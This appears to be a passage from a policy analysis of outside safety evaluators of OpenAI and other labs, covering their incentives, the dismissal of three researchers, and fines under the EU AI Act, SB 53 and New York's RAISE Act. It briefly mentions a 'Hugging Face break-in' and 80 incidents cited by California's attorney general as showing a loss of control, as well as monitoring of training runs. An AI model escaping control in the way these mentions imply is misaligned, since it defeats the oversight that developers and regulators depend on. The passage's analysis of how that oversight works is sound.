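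Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. As with SecureBio, the models predict some pressure on Transluce to please the company in the meantime. Transluce's promise to list the requests OpenAI refused counteracts that pressure, because it commits Transluce to publishing something unwelcome to OpenAI before knowing what OpenAI will refuse.

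Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The newsletter thezvi compares this to contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that money isn't its only concern. The models predict that Goodfire's work will help OpenAI fix flaws, because OpenAI wants to know about them, and that the public will learn less from the work.

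Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much about its scope or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The different terms also make the results hard to combine. If Apollo finds a problem and Transluce doesn't, the reason could be a difference in their skill, questions or access.

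### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

The researchers were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, which takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers have instead drawn attention to OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the same week as the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, but nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

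Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company gives evaluators too little access. Without knowing what the researchers shared, and with whom, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting real secrets or discouraging candour.

The effect on other employees may be similar either way. An engineer who saw three colleagues fired over contact with outsiders, and who isn't sure where they crossed the line, will probably say less to Apollo. The dismissals could also make hidden findings less likely to leak, which would reduce what an auditor stands to lose by hiding one. But the three researchers have criticised OpenAI loudly since they left, so firing people also brings bad publicity.

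California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an engineer would be safer reporting such a danger to the attorney general than to METR.

### Who could punish a developer?

None of these evaluators can fine a developer or block a model, so the outside reaction, L, has to come from somebody else.

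Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would suffer only if customers, officials or voters chose to react. OpenAI nevertheless cites it as one reason for its new assessments.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Unlike METR, an expert appointed by the Commission would report to a principal with the power to punish.

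However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal, so OpenAI may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. Evaluators inside the companies are examining this kind of model, and the problems they find may be the hardest for the Commission to punish.

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

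Federal measures are only proposals. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows why companies should have to report such incidents. He has also asked to co-sponsor the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. Congress has passed neither bill, so developers can't treat either as a reliable part of L.

### How large are the fines?

The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

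OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $20 billion is a cautious round figure for a leading developer. The figures in the last column of the table rest on the earlier assumption that carelessness raises the chance of a bad report by 40 percentage points, and on two more: that every bad report leads to the maximum fine and that nobody else reacts.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Largest gain from cutting corners that the fine could deter |
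|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | $240 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | $400,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $400,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | $1.2 million |

A developer of this size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A single state fine wouldn't deter it from a shortcut that saved $40 million. Even 80 violations, each fined the maximum under SB 53, would add only $32 million to the expected cost of carelessness.

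The European fine is large enough in principle to deter the same shortcut, but the developer would have to believe that at least one bad report in six would lead to the maximum fine. That is a lot to expect when the regulator's powers are new, the exemption for research is disputed and smaller penalties are available. But the Commission could also keep a model off the European market, and a developer might fear losing a year of European sales more than the fine.

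Losses from lawsuits are harder to estimate. California sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced its four assessors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court could order OpenAI to change how it works as well as to pay, so the suit may add more to L than all the state fines together. The suit also gives every developer a reason to be careful about what it lets evaluators write down. The models therefore predict that developers will both take more care and sign tighter contracts with evaluators.

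Whether an auditor's finding leads to a fine depends on what the auditor checks. Under SB 53 a developer can be liable for breaking its own published safety framework, so a breach is one of the easiest findings for a prosecutor to use. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic, however, lets METR report on Anthropic's practices. If METR found that Anthropic had skipped a test its framework required, California's attorney general could act on that finding much more easily than on a judgement that a model was riskier than Anthropic believed.

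Illinois has gone further than the other states. Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report will have less reason to fear that the company will stop using auditors altogether. It may still fear that the company will hire a different evaluator the next year. Gujarat's annual audits were also compulsory, but that alone didn't make its auditors truthful.
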